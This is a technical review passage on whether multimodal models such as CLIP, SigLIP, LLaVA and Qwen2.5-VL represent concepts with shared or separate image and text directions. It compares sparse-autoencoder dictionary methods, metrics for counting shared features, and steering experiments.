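| An image and a text dictionary | 0.560 |
| The same, only the most stable 10% of latents in each | 0.34 |
| The same, only the most stable 5% of latents in each | 0.27 |

Random error seems to explain only a small part of the distance between modalities. If the errors in different dictionaries are unrelated, they shrink every measured cosine by about the same factor. Two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of about 0.83 instead of 1, so correcting the measured cosine of 0.44 between modalities would give roughly $0.44 / 0.83 = 0.53$. The distance would fall only from 0.56 to 0.47.

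The last two rows are a bigger problem for the separate-directions view. Stable latents are those that reappear when the team retrains the dictionary, and for the most stable ones the distance between modalities is only half as large. The other latents may be poor estimates of anything in the model, or some concepts may really be better aligned. Lee and colleagues note that contrastive training should pull $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ together in proportion to the average of $z_i^2$, so the pull would be strongest for common or strongly active concepts.

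Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, provide some support for the second explanation. They trained several dictionaries of 4,096 latents on SigLIP2, and in each one, 512 latents accounted for about 99% of the total activation. These 512 latents were nearly the same in every dictionary (a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for all latents), so the most stable latents are probably the most used. If so, the average concept may have an angle of 61 degrees, while the most used concepts may be closer to the 43 degrees that a distance of 0.27 implies.

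### Why a joint dictionary splits a concept

Many researchers train one dictionary on image and text vectors together, hoping to find latents that respond to both. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most latents in such dictionaries fire almost exclusively for one modality. Researchers call it a modality split when a concept activates one latent for images and a different one for text. Lee and colleagues show that separate directions for images and text would produce this split, because training rewards accurate reconstruction.

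Take a single concept with strength 1, so that the image vector is $\phi$ and the caption vector is $\psi$, and let $\rho = \phi \cdot \psi$ be the cosine between them. A dictionary with two spare latents can reconstruct both vectors perfectly by using $\phi$ as the direction of one latent and $\psi$ as the direction of the other.

If the dictionary uses one latent for both, it has to choose a single direction $w$ of length 1. It can rebuild only the part of each vector that lies along $w$, which keeps $(w \cdot \phi)^2$ of the image vector's squared length and $(w \cdot \psi)^2$ of the caption vector's. The best compromise is the bisector, the direction halfway between the two:

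$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\|\phi + \psi\|} \qquad\qquad (w \cdot \phi)^2 = (w \cdot \psi)^2 = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

With the measured cosine of 0.489, the latent keeps $(1 + 0.489)/2$, or about 74%, of each vector's squared length and loses about 26%. The losses from the two vectors add up to 0.511, the cosine distance between them.

Limiting how many latents can fire at once doesn't discourage the split. A picture activates the image latent and a caption activates the text latent, so each input still uses one latent for the concept. The split only requires an extra slot in the dictionary. For $n$ concepts, Lee and colleagues prove that a dictionary with at least $2n$ latents does best when every direction has its own latent.

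A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions. Merging two equally important directions adds an error of 1 minus their cosine, so merging the closest directions adds the least error, whether or not they have the same meaning. Suppose the image directions for horses and zebras are 30 degrees apart. Merging them adds an error of about 0.13, while merging the image direction for horses with the text direction for "horse" adds 0.51. The smaller dictionary would probably end up with a latent for pictures of horse-like animals instead of a multimodal horse feature.

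These proofs assume that concepts are extremely rare and that only one latent fires per input, conditions that real dictionaries don't fully meet. The team also tested dictionaries on artificial data whose 3,072 true directions they knew. The joint dictionary had 8,192 latents, more than enough for each direction to have its own. Yet when a concept's two directions were close but not identical, the joint dictionary tended to merge them, and its errors increased. A latent that responds to both pictures and words may therefore be a compromise between two directions.

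A split is equally poor evidence that there are two directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many latents whose directions are almost unrelated to modality but which still fire for only one modality. They attribute this to the threshold a latent must pass. If pictures of dogs reach 1.2 on some direction, captions about dogs reach 0.9 and the threshold is 1, only the pictures activate the latent, even though both kinds of input use the same direction. The number of shared latents also depends on the type of dictionary. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, found more of them in the same four models with a dictionary that selects its latents one after another.

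Dhimoïla and colleagues created artificial data in which every shared concept had the same direction in both modalities. An ordinary dictionary matched the true concepts with an accuracy of only 0.29, and adding a training term that rewards similar activations for a picture and its caption raised this to 0.52. In Lee and colleagues' artificial data, however, an ordinary joint dictionary worked well when the directions were identical. The two teams used different kinds of dictionary and generated their data differently, so it isn't clear which result applies better to real models. The measured angles are stronger evidence for separate directions than the split of a concept into two latents, because the angles don't depend on how many latents a single dictionary assigns to the concept.

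### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues keep the two dictionaries separate and match their latents after training. They find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, then renumber the text latents so that each has the same number as its partner, which leaves the directions unchanged.

Lee and colleagues compared this with two methods that encourage shared latents during training. One is the alignment term from Dhimoïla and colleagues. The other, from Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, is a penalty that is lower when a picture and its caption activate the same latent than when they activate two different ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a single concept, either method with enough weight makes the dictionary replace the two exact directions with their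 bisector.

All the dictionaries in the comparison used vectors from a small version of CLIP for 2.8 million captioned pictures, and each method had the same total number of parameters. To test retrieval, the team compared pictures and captions by their latent activations alone and counted how often the right match came first. They also classified ImageNet photographs by comparing the photographs' activations with those of the class names.

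| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption first | Right picture first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Joint, with alignment term | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Joint, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, before matching | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, after matching | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

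Matching more than doubled the best retrieval scores of the joint dictionaries without increasing the reconstruction error. The errors also fit the theory. The ordinary joint dictionary reconstructs its inputs almost as well as the separate dictionaries do, as expected if it gives each direction its own latent. With the group-sparse penalty, which encourages sharing, the error rises by about a sixth.

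The matched dictionaries also helped with editing. The team took the text latent for a category such as "elephant", found the matching image latent, and added its direction to the vectors of photographs without elephants. They then searched for the photographs most similar to the edited vectors, and pictures with elephants ranked higher than with the other methods. This suggests that a concept's image direction works better than a compromise direction for changing an image vector.

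The matched dictionaries did less well at classification. The group-sparse penalty did slightly better than them on the small CLIP model and much better on larger ones. On a large OpenCLIP model, the group-sparse penalty reached 53.9%, the ordinary joint dictionary 50.9% and the matched dictionaries 42.4%. There would be no obvious reason for the matched dictionaries to score lower if every concept had a clean pair of directions and the matching found them.

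The matching misses many pairs. It paired the image latent and the text latent that best identified the object for only 29 of the 65 labelled categories, though this is more than the 16 for which the ordinary joint dictionary used one latent for both. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the team also tried rotating one set of activations onto the other, which lets each latent correspond to a mixture of several. This ranked the right caption first 25.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one matching. Papadimitriou and colleagues similarly found that an image latent for surfboards was linked to a cluster of text latents for related descriptions. So the simplest version of the view, with exactly one image direction and one text direction for each concept, is probably also wrong.

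### One unit can read two directions

Even if a concept has two directions in one layer, a single unit in a later layer can respond to both, as the latent in the toy network did. If the unit's weights point along the bisector of two directions 61 degrees apart, $w \cdot \phi$ and $w \cdot \psi$ are both about 0.86, so the unit responds equally to the picture and the word.

The same two directions can also be described as one shared direction with something added for each modality:

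$$\phi = 0.86\,w + 0.51\,p \qquad\qquad \psi = 0.86\,w - 0.51\,p$$

where $p$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $w$. This comes close to how Dhimoïla and colleagues see the models. They added their alignment term to dictionaries for six versions of CLIP and SigLIP, then removed every latent that fired for only one modality. The modality gap nearly disappeared. Recall in retrieval changed by about 0.02 or less for five of the models and by 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model. They conclude that shared latents carry all the information that links pictures to captions.

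This is consistent with the measured angles. A model can match a picture with its caption using only what the two vectors have in common, and a latent along the bisector captures that even if it rebuilds neither vector exactly. The results conflict on whether the alignment term is useful. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that it made shared latents much more important for alignment, while in Lee and colleagues' comparison it slightly worsened retrieval. Lee and colleagues added it to a different type of dictionary, which may explain the difference.

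All these measurements also come from the final vectors of models whose image and text encoders are separate networks. No later unit in such a model takes both kinds of vector as input. A language model that accepts images processes images and text through the same layers, so common directions would be more useful there. Lee and colleagues leave such models to future work. Their result also has little bearing on CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, because that neuron receives both pictures and written words through the vision encoder.

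The evidence from language models is mixed. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained joint dictionaries on two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found latents that respond to image regions and text with the same meaning. They added a penalty that encourages latents to cover whole objects instead of scattered patches. In the earlier layer, this raised the share of latents with consistent meanings in both modalities by 4.3%, even though the penalty applied only to image positions, so some of the mismatch between pictures and words came from how the dictionary divided up the pictures. But they didn't measure a separate direction for each modality, so the shared latents could still be compromises between text and image directions.

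In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that pictures keep a separate representation for most of the network. They cite the late convergence that Venhoff and colleagues observed, along with an earlier finding that image vectors enter a language model nearly perpendicular to its word vectors. In the 18-layer model PaliGemma, they copied the activations at image positions from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. This barely changed the model's output (an average divergence of 0.20, where 0 means no change). Doing the same at text positions changed it far more (34.23). They conclude that image vectors change very little through the network, and that the text positions retrieve information from them late.

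The result of the copying experiment has another possible explanation. If the last layers make little use of the image positions, replacing the vectors at those positions will have little effect, however much the vectors have changed. In every layer of PaliGemma, an image position received much less attention on average than a text position. The near-perpendicular starting point also depends on comparing image vectors with input word vectors. In Krojer and colleagues' study, image vectors were much more similar to mid-network text vectors than to input word vectors.

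A more direct test would train separate image and text dictionaries on a middle layer of a language model and measure the angles between matched latents. The image-only and text-only dictionaries from the *MMDiff* work aren't well suited to this because both started from the same text dictionary, which would tend to make the directions look more alike than they are.

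## How many dictionary features are shared, and whether the count depends on the method

The three views predict different numbers of shared features. If a model forms one unit per concept, most features for things that can appear in a picture should respond to both words and pictures. If the model translates pictures into concepts learned from text, few features should respond only to pictures, at least in later layers. If the model uses separate directions for words and pictures, shared features should be rare.

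Published counts of shared features vary widely. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost all features in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 fire for only one modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied three of those models and described the vast majority of features as shared. In a language model that accepts images, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, classed fewer than 5% of the features they could label as multimodal. Much of the disagreement comes from how the teams count.

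### Three scores for the same latent

Most studies compare how strongly a latent fires on pictures and on their captions. For $m$ captioned pictures, let $a_i$ be a latent's activation on picture $i$ and $t_i$ its activation on the caption. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calculates the picture's share of each pair's total activation and averages the shares, $R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{a_i}{a_i + t_i}$. Papadimitriou and colleagues sum the activations first and then take the pictures' share, $\mu = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i + \sum_i t_i}$. Dhimoïla and colleagues do the same with squared activations, $\mu_{\text{sq}} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_i t_i^2}$.

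$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{a_i}{a_i + t_i} \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i + \sum_i t_i} \qquad \mu_{\text{sq}} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_i t_i^2}$$

Each score runs from 0 for a latent that fires only on text to 1 for one that fires only on images, but the three scores can differ widely for the same latent. For example, a latent might fire at 9, 0, 0 and 0 on four pictures and at 1 on each of their captions. The first score is $0.9/4 = 0.23$, which is closer to the text end. The second is $9/13 = 0.69$, which is closer to the image end. The third is $81/85 = 0.953$. Dhimoïla and colleagues call a latent shared only if its score lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so they would class this one as image-only.

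They define a latent's "energy" as its mean squared activation. Papadimitriou and colleagues define it as the mean activation without squaring, so "energy-weighted" results from the two papers measure different things.

The cut-offs differ as well. A range of 0.05 to 0.95 is generous, since a latent can have 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other and still count as shared. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that this matters little because most scores are close to 0, 0.5 or 1. Papadimitriou and colleagues show the whole distribution, which peaks at 0 and 1 and has a smaller cluster around 0.5.

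Yan and colleagues instead call a latent cross-modal if its score is within one standard deviation of the dictionary's average. This rule can't show how common shared features are. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of latents fall within that range, whatever the average is. Even if every latent in a dictionary fired mainly on text, with scores spread around 0.1, about two-thirds would count as cross-modal. Yan and colleagues describe cross-modal features as the majority, but they also report that most features of the original CLIP lean towards text.

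### What the studies counted

The table lists the main studies. The first three use the output vectors of models with separate image and text encoders, and the last two use layers inside language models that accept images.

| Study | Model | Dictionary | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | CLIP and DeCLIP, a variant | 1,024 latents | Captioned pictures | "Majority" cross-modal, by a relative cut-off |
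| Papadimitriou and colleagues | CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, AIMv2 | 4,096 latents in the main stability test | 600,000 vectors from COCO | Most latents image-only or text-only |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | Six versions of CLIP and SigLIP | 8 latents per dimension, with a penalty that encourages sharing | 1 million vectors from LAION, a web collection | "Vast majority" shared |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layers 5 to 20 | 32 latents per dimension | Pictures with machine-written captions | Layer 5: 18% image-only, 5% text-only, 77% both |
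| Lanza and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B, layer 24 | 131,072 latents, of which they examined 5,000 | Questions and answers about pictures | 16% image-only, 79% text-only, 5% shared |

The percentages in the last row are shares of the 2,893 labeled latents. Multimodal latents make up only 2.6% of all 5,000 latents.

The mix of training data affects the count too. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on seven mixtures, ranging from five image vectors per text vector to five text vectors per image vector. The more images a mixture contained, the more image latents the dictionary learned. The most active latents stayed much the same, so most of the change was among latents that rarely fire.

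Even with a fixed dictionary, the count depends on the examples used to label the latents. Lanza and colleagues labelled the first 1,000 latents twice. They found 19 multimodal latents using examples from LLaVA-NeXT's own data and nine using examples from COCO.

### Latents that fire for both but mean different things

None of the three scores depends on meaning, so a latent that fires equally on pictures of dogs and captions about taxes would score 0.5 and count as perfectly shared.

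A latent in a real dictionary can respond to unrelated things in images and text. Liao and colleagues had one model describe the image regions that most activate each latent, and had another summarise these descriptions and the activating text separately. They called a latent multimodal if both summaries made sense, and consistent if the second model also judged the summaries to be related. In one of their dictionaries, a latent responds to pug dogs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in pictures and to descriptions of Pomeranians in text.

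Mismatches of this kind are the norm. Only about 30% of the multimodal latents in their ordinary dictionaries were consistent, although any score above zero was enough to qualify. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of describable latents that respond to related things in both modalities:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictionary: multimodal | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
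| Consistent, among the multimodal | 29.4% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| **Multimodal and consistent** | **22.7%** | **25.2%** | **21.9%** | **20.2%** |
| Structured dictionary: multimodal | 72.1% | 48.2% | 40.4% | 54.9% |
| Consistent, among the multimodal | 33.7% | 36.6% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| **Multimodal and consistent** | **24.3%** | **17.6%** | **14.1%** | **17.5%** |

In the ordinary dictionaries, between a fifth and a quarter of the latents pass both tests, and the share hardly changes with depth. This doesn't fit well with the translation view, under which we would expect more shared features in later layers. The share of image-only latents even rises, from 18% in layer 5 to 27% in layer 20.

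Lanza and colleagues used a stricter standard. For each latent, they had a model write one short description of the five pictures that activated it most and another of the five texts that did. They counted the latent as multimodal only if two CLIP-type models both rated the two descriptions above 0.8 for similarity. Otherwise, they labelled it text-only or image-only, depending on which description fitted its examples better. The pug-and-umpire latent would therefore get one of those labels, although Liao and colleagues count it as multimodal.

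The result depends heavily on the threshold of 0.8, which is a judgement call. Of the 249 latents in this comparison, 223 pass at 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. The two studies also used different models, layers and texts, so the gap between 5% and roughly 22% is weak evidence about whether LLaVA or Qwen has the larger proportion of shared features.

Some single-modality latents represent things with no obvious counterpart in the other modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues show an image-only latent for badly cropped pictures and a text-only latent for lists of names. Yan and colleagues found an image-dominant feature for repeating patterns, which captions seldom mention. But Dhimoïla and colleagues also show an image-only latent for sport, which captions often mention.

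### Weighting features by how much they do

A raw count gives a latent that fires once in a million inputs the same weight as one that fires constantly. Weighting each latent by its activation seems fairer. In the dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues, this makes the split between shared and single-modality latents more extreme, with single-modality latents accounting for nearly all of the activation.

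However, the modality gap may account for much of that activation. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the most energetic single-modality latents in their dictionaries were near-copies of each other. The text-only ones had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96, never fired together, and between them fired on 46% of all inputs, which is almost every text if half the inputs are text. They act as a single marker for text, split across many latents. A raw count includes this marker many times, and weighting by activation makes it dominate the total. Papadimitriou and colleagues used a different type of dictionary, but many of their most active latents also separate images from text almost perfectly.

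A better question for the three views is which latents bring a picture close to its own caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score for every pair of latents. If $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ on a picture, $z'_j$ is the activation of latent $j$ on its caption, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions, then

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i\, z'_j\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

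where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over matching pairs. Suppose that an image latent for surfboards fires at 2 on half of the pictures, and a text latent for surfboards fires at 1 on the captions of those same pictures. The average product is 1. If the cosine between their directions is 0.49, the bridge score is also 0.49. It would be zero if the latents never fired on the same pair or if their directions were perpendicular.

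The dictionary rebuilds the picture as $\sum_i z_i d_i$ and the caption as $\sum_j z'_j d_j$. The dot product of these two sums is $\sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$. Each bridge score is the average contribution of one pair of features to this dot product, so the scores add up to the average similarity between a rebuilt picture and its rebuilt caption.

To compare shared and single-modality latents, Dhimoïla and colleagues add up the bridge scores of all pairs that include at least one shared latent and divide by the total for the remaining pairs. A ratio of 4 means that pairs with a shared latent account for 80% of the total bridge score. The ratio somewhat favours shared latents, because a pair with one shared and one single-modality latent adds its whole score to the shared total.

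The ratio also depends on the dictionary. For the smaller CLIP model, shared latents were involved in 25% to 66% of the similarity across five common types of dictionary, all with eight latents per dimension and about 20 active at once. With 64 latents per dimension and about 50 active, the range was 53% to 73%.

Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, has the lowest figure in both comparisons, even though Costa and colleagues had found more shared latents with it. Evidently, a dictionary can contain many shared latents that contribute little to matching pictures with captions.

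### Dictionaries that learn to share

Some researchers build sharing into the training. Dhimoïla and colleagues start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption, which is that a truly shared concept has the same energy in both modalities:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_k^2 \mid \text{image}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z_k^2 \mid \text{text}\big]$$

Equal energy is not enough to make a latent shared, as the dogs-and-taxes latent shows. Their training term asks for more. It rewards the dictionary when a picture and its own caption activate the same latents in similar proportions:

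$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b} \cos\big(z^{(n)}, z'^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch, $z^{(n)}$ and $z'^{(n)}$ list all the activations for the $n$th picture and its caption, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward.

The table compares matching pursuit with and without this term. The second column gives the ratio above as a percentage. The last column gives the drop in recall (how often the model ranks the right match first) when the team removes every single-modality latent.

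| Model | Similarity involving shared latents | Reconstruction error | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 25% → 81% | 0.141 → 0.163 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP, larger | 61% → 80% | 0.207 → 0.213 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 80% → 94% | 0.246 → 0.257 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 90% → 94% | 0.244 → 0.253 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 58% → 69% | 0.212 → 0.214 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
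| SigLIP2 | 42% → 60% | 0.115 → 0.115 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

Reconstruction error rises only slightly, except in the smaller CLIP model, where it rises by about 16%. That model is also the only one in which the ratio increases by more than a factor of ten. In the other five it increases by a factor of between 1.6 and 4, although the paper reports a more than tenfold increase across models.

The structured dictionaries of Liao and colleagues divide each picture into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches. The loss penalizes latents that fire in several regions and regions that use many latents, but it doesn't reward latents for responding to text. The dictionaries still explain over 99% of the variance, with about 180 to 215 active latents per position instead of 256.

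In every layer of these dictionaries, a larger share of the multimodal latents were consistent, but fewer latents were multimodal. The share of latents passing both tests rose only in layer 5. In layer 15, the multimodal share dropped from 68% to 40%, while image-only latents rose from 27% to 58% and text-only latents fell from 5% to 2%, so the penalties seem to have turned many multimodal latents into image-only ones.

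Other methods train features to be shared. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) connect a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model through a layer of sparse latents, and train each latent's activations on pictures and their captions to rise and fall together. They cite VL-SAE as an earlier method that studies concepts from both modalities in one shared sparse space. SAVERA uses separate decoders for pictures and text, so the same latent can have one direction for images and another for text, much as in the matched dictionaries of Lee and colleagues.

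Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, use the text vectors of a fixed list of words as features, rotated to suit the image vectors. Every feature therefore has a verbal meaning by design, and counting shared features would be pointless. They argue that text directions cannot fully rebuild an image vector because images and text have different geometry, so they only try to preserve how similar the images are to one another.

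### Whether training finds the sharing or creates it

A dictionary trained with a reward for shared latents will probably produce some, whether or not the model has shared concepts. Dhimoïla and colleagues saw an extreme case when they varied the weight of their reward term. Below about $10^{-4}$ the term had almost no effect. Above $10^{-3}$ the dictionary learned latents that fire on every input. These make any picture resemble any caption, and they count as shared although they carry no information. The researchers therefore used the largest weight that lowered the explained variance by less than 0.05. This avoids the useless latents but limits only the damage to reconstruction, so it can't guarantee that the remaining shared latents reflect the model.

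To check for invented sharing, the team created artificial data in which each concept had clearly different directions for images and text. The dictionaries recovered the true concepts about equally well without the term (matching accuracy 0.83) and with it (0.81). When the directions were nearly identical (cosine 0.999), the term helped a great deal, as described in the previous section.

This is the right kind of control, but it tests only two angles, and the disputed cases may lie between them. The dictionaries also had as many latents as there were true concepts, a number that is unknown for a real model. Lee and colleagues proved that a strong enough alignment term replaces two separate directions with their bisector, so the outcome must depend on both the term's weight and the angle between the directions. Repeating the test over a range of angles and weights would show where the term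 starts to merge separate directions.

A useful control for real models would be to train the same dictionary with shuffled captions, so that the loss term rewards agreement between pictures and unrelated text. If the number of shared latents rose about as much as with the correct captions, the term would be creating them. A much smaller rise would mean that at least some of the sharing comes from the model.

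In five of the six models, removing all single-modality latents from the dictionaries trained without the term lowered recall by less than 0.04. The shared latents were therefore nearly sufficient to match pictures with captions, even though training did not reward sharing. For these models, the term seems mostly to strengthen a structure that is already there. The exception is the smaller CLIP, where recall fell by 0.224 and the term changes the result most. Researchers often use this model because it is small, but it would be risky to generalise from it.

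### Different seeds give different features

Any count also assumes that retraining the dictionary would produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets a dictionary's starting weights. With about 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models, with two datasets and several types of dictionary. They conclude that a dictionary is useful for breaking up activations but is not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

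The 132 multimodal latents in LLaVA can't be read as 132 concepts that the model shares between modalities, because training the dictionary with another seed might produce a rather different set. The percentage of latents that are multimodal may still be reliable. Two dictionaries could contain different features but the same share of multimodal ones, just as two random samples of voters contain different people but can give nearly the same result. Researchers could check this by repeating the count for several seeds and reporting how much the percentage varies.

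Rarely used latents are the least stable, but they often still have a clear meaning. Papadimitriou and colleagues found rare latents for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. Rare latents far outnumber common ones, so they largely determine any unweighted count.

Stability also depends on the type of dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents. Dhimoïla and colleagues found the same for CLIP, where the average distance between dictionaries trained with different seeds was 0.07 for ReLU and 0.31 for TopK. For matching pursuit it was 0.15, and adding the alignment term raised it to 0.22. On this measure, the Iso-Energy assumption made dictionaries less stable, although the team had introduced it partly to guide them towards more stable solutions.

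## Whether shared features change what a model does with both words and pictures

A latent can fire on both a photograph and a word even if it has no effect on the model's output, or affects the output only when the model reads text. In the most convincing test of whether it matters for both, researchers take a direction $v$ from one modality, such as the average difference in activations between sentences about happy people and sentences about sad people. They add it to the activations while the model processes the other modality, $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and repeat this with randomly chosen features at equal strength as a control.

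Comparing the result with random features matters because any large enough change to a model's activations can change its answer. Suppose that adding a direction for "red" found in text makes a model call 60% of orange pictures red. If adding random features does this for only 5% of the pictures, the text direction has a specific effect on how the model handles colour in pictures. But if random features do it for 50%, most of the effect comes from disrupting the model generally.

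The experiments in earlier sections covered parts of this test. Ablation in GPT-J changed captions for pictures, and steering changed what Claude wrote about itself and how it drew faces in code. Kravets and colleagues came closest to the full test by steering text features at image positions, but this seldom worked until they trained the adapter for it.

### Tracing one neuron's effect through CLIP

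Even a single neuron's effect is hard to measure. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied CLIP models with vision transformers, in which layers of neurons alternate with layers of attention heads. A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the final image vector without passing through any later layer. In CLIP, the direct effects of a layer's neurons are nearly the same for every image, so measuring only these effects would make the neurons seem to do almost nothing.

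Switching a neuron off and measuring the total change is also misleading, because many neurons carry the same information and later layers can compensate for a missing one.

The authors therefore measured what a neuron contributes through the later attention heads, which they call its second-order effect:

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\; a_i^{h}(I)\; P\,W^{h} w$$

Here $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ of image $I$, and $a_i^h(I)$ is the attention weight from the class token to that position in head $h$. The other terms are the same for every image: $w$ is the vector the neuron writes, $W^h$ is the matrix the head applies to it, and $P$ maps the result into the space that images share with captions. A neuron therefore has a large effect if it is active at positions that later heads attend to.

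In a 12-layer model, replacing the second-order effects of all layer 9 neurons with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages, which lets later layers compensate, reduced it to 52.3%. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images, and replacing it with its average for the other images barely changed accuracy.

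The effect also lies close to a single direction in the shared space. That direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance, but using it in place of the full effect hardly reduced accuracy, so the rest seems to matter little for classification.

Because the direction lies in the shared space, the researchers could describe it as a sum of a few text vectors. The words for one neuron include "snowy", "frost" and "advent", while other neurons combine unrelated things, such as ships and cars. These neurons clearly affect which captions a picture matches, but they are part of the vision encoder, so they can't affect how CLIP processes a caption. The researchers also ablated whole layers at a time, so the 2% figure may not hold for every neuron.

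### Vision features that change written answers

A language model that accepts images offers a better test, because a change in the vision encoder can affect what the model writes. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained dictionaries on CLIP's vision encoder and scored each latent for monosemanticity, or how narrowly it responds to one thing. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent. In 1,000 comparisons between two sets of images, the set people chose as more focused was the one with the higher score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the scores were far apart.

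The highest-scoring neurons in CLIP's own layers reached 0.01, while the best latents reached 1.00. The scores use image similarities from DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, so a high score is evidence of a clear visual feature. A multimodal latent that responds to both spiders and the written word "spider" would probably score low, because the two look very different.

The team then inserted a dictionary between CLIP and the language model in LLaVA 1.5 and set one latent to a fixed value at every image position. When LLaVA was given a blank white picture and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" latent made it write a poem about pencils. Lowering a "knife" latent made LLaVA leave the knives out of its description of a cutting board, but it still mentioned the strawberries.

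For a larger test, they asked LLaVA to name what a picture showed in one word, then used CLIP to compare that word with the images that most activated the steered latent. Steering raised the similarity from 0.212 to 0.259 for the white picture and from 0.211 to 0.263 for photographs. A random ImageNet label scores 0.185 against a picture and the correct label scores 0.283, so each increase was about half the gap between them. They didn't steer random latents and compare the answers with the same images. But steering that only disrupted the model should produce unrelated words and scores closer to 0.185, so the effect is probably specific to the steered latent.

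This shows that the language model uses these features when it describes a picture. The team changed only the vision encoder, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses anything similar when it processes text.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, placed a dictionary inside the language model of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, where text and images pass through the same layers. A 72-billion-parameter model described what activated each of the dictionary's latents, and human judges found 75% of a sample of these descriptions correct. One latent responds to joy and celebration. When shown a joyful picture and asked how it felt, LLaVA normally replied that it had no feelings, but it expressed happiness when the team held this latent at a high value. They steered text and image positions together, so it isn't clear which caused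 the change.

Lanza and colleagues used a dictionary of the same design to steer one image-only, one text-only and one multimodal latent while the model told a story, with and without a picture. The multimodal latent seemed to change the story most, and the effects were generally stronger with a picture. Because they tested only one latent of each kind, the difference may have more to do with the particular latents than with their modality.

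### Directions that cross from one modality to the other

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took directions from text-only language models and applied them to vision-language models built from those models. In a simple demonstration, they showed PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange picture and added a text dictionary's direction for "red" at the image positions. As they increased the strength, the most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

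They also tested whether such directions improve answers to questions about pictures. For their best method, they averaged the activations at words that express a concept, such as words for spatial relations, and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. They chose the layer and strength using a separate set of questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 150 test questions per task, so each question counts for about 0.7 points.

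| Model | Task | Accuracy without steering | Steering text positions | Steering image positions | Steering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | Spatial relations | 76.0% | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | Spatial relations | 79.3% | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
| Idefics3 8B | Spatial relations | 73.3% | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | Counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
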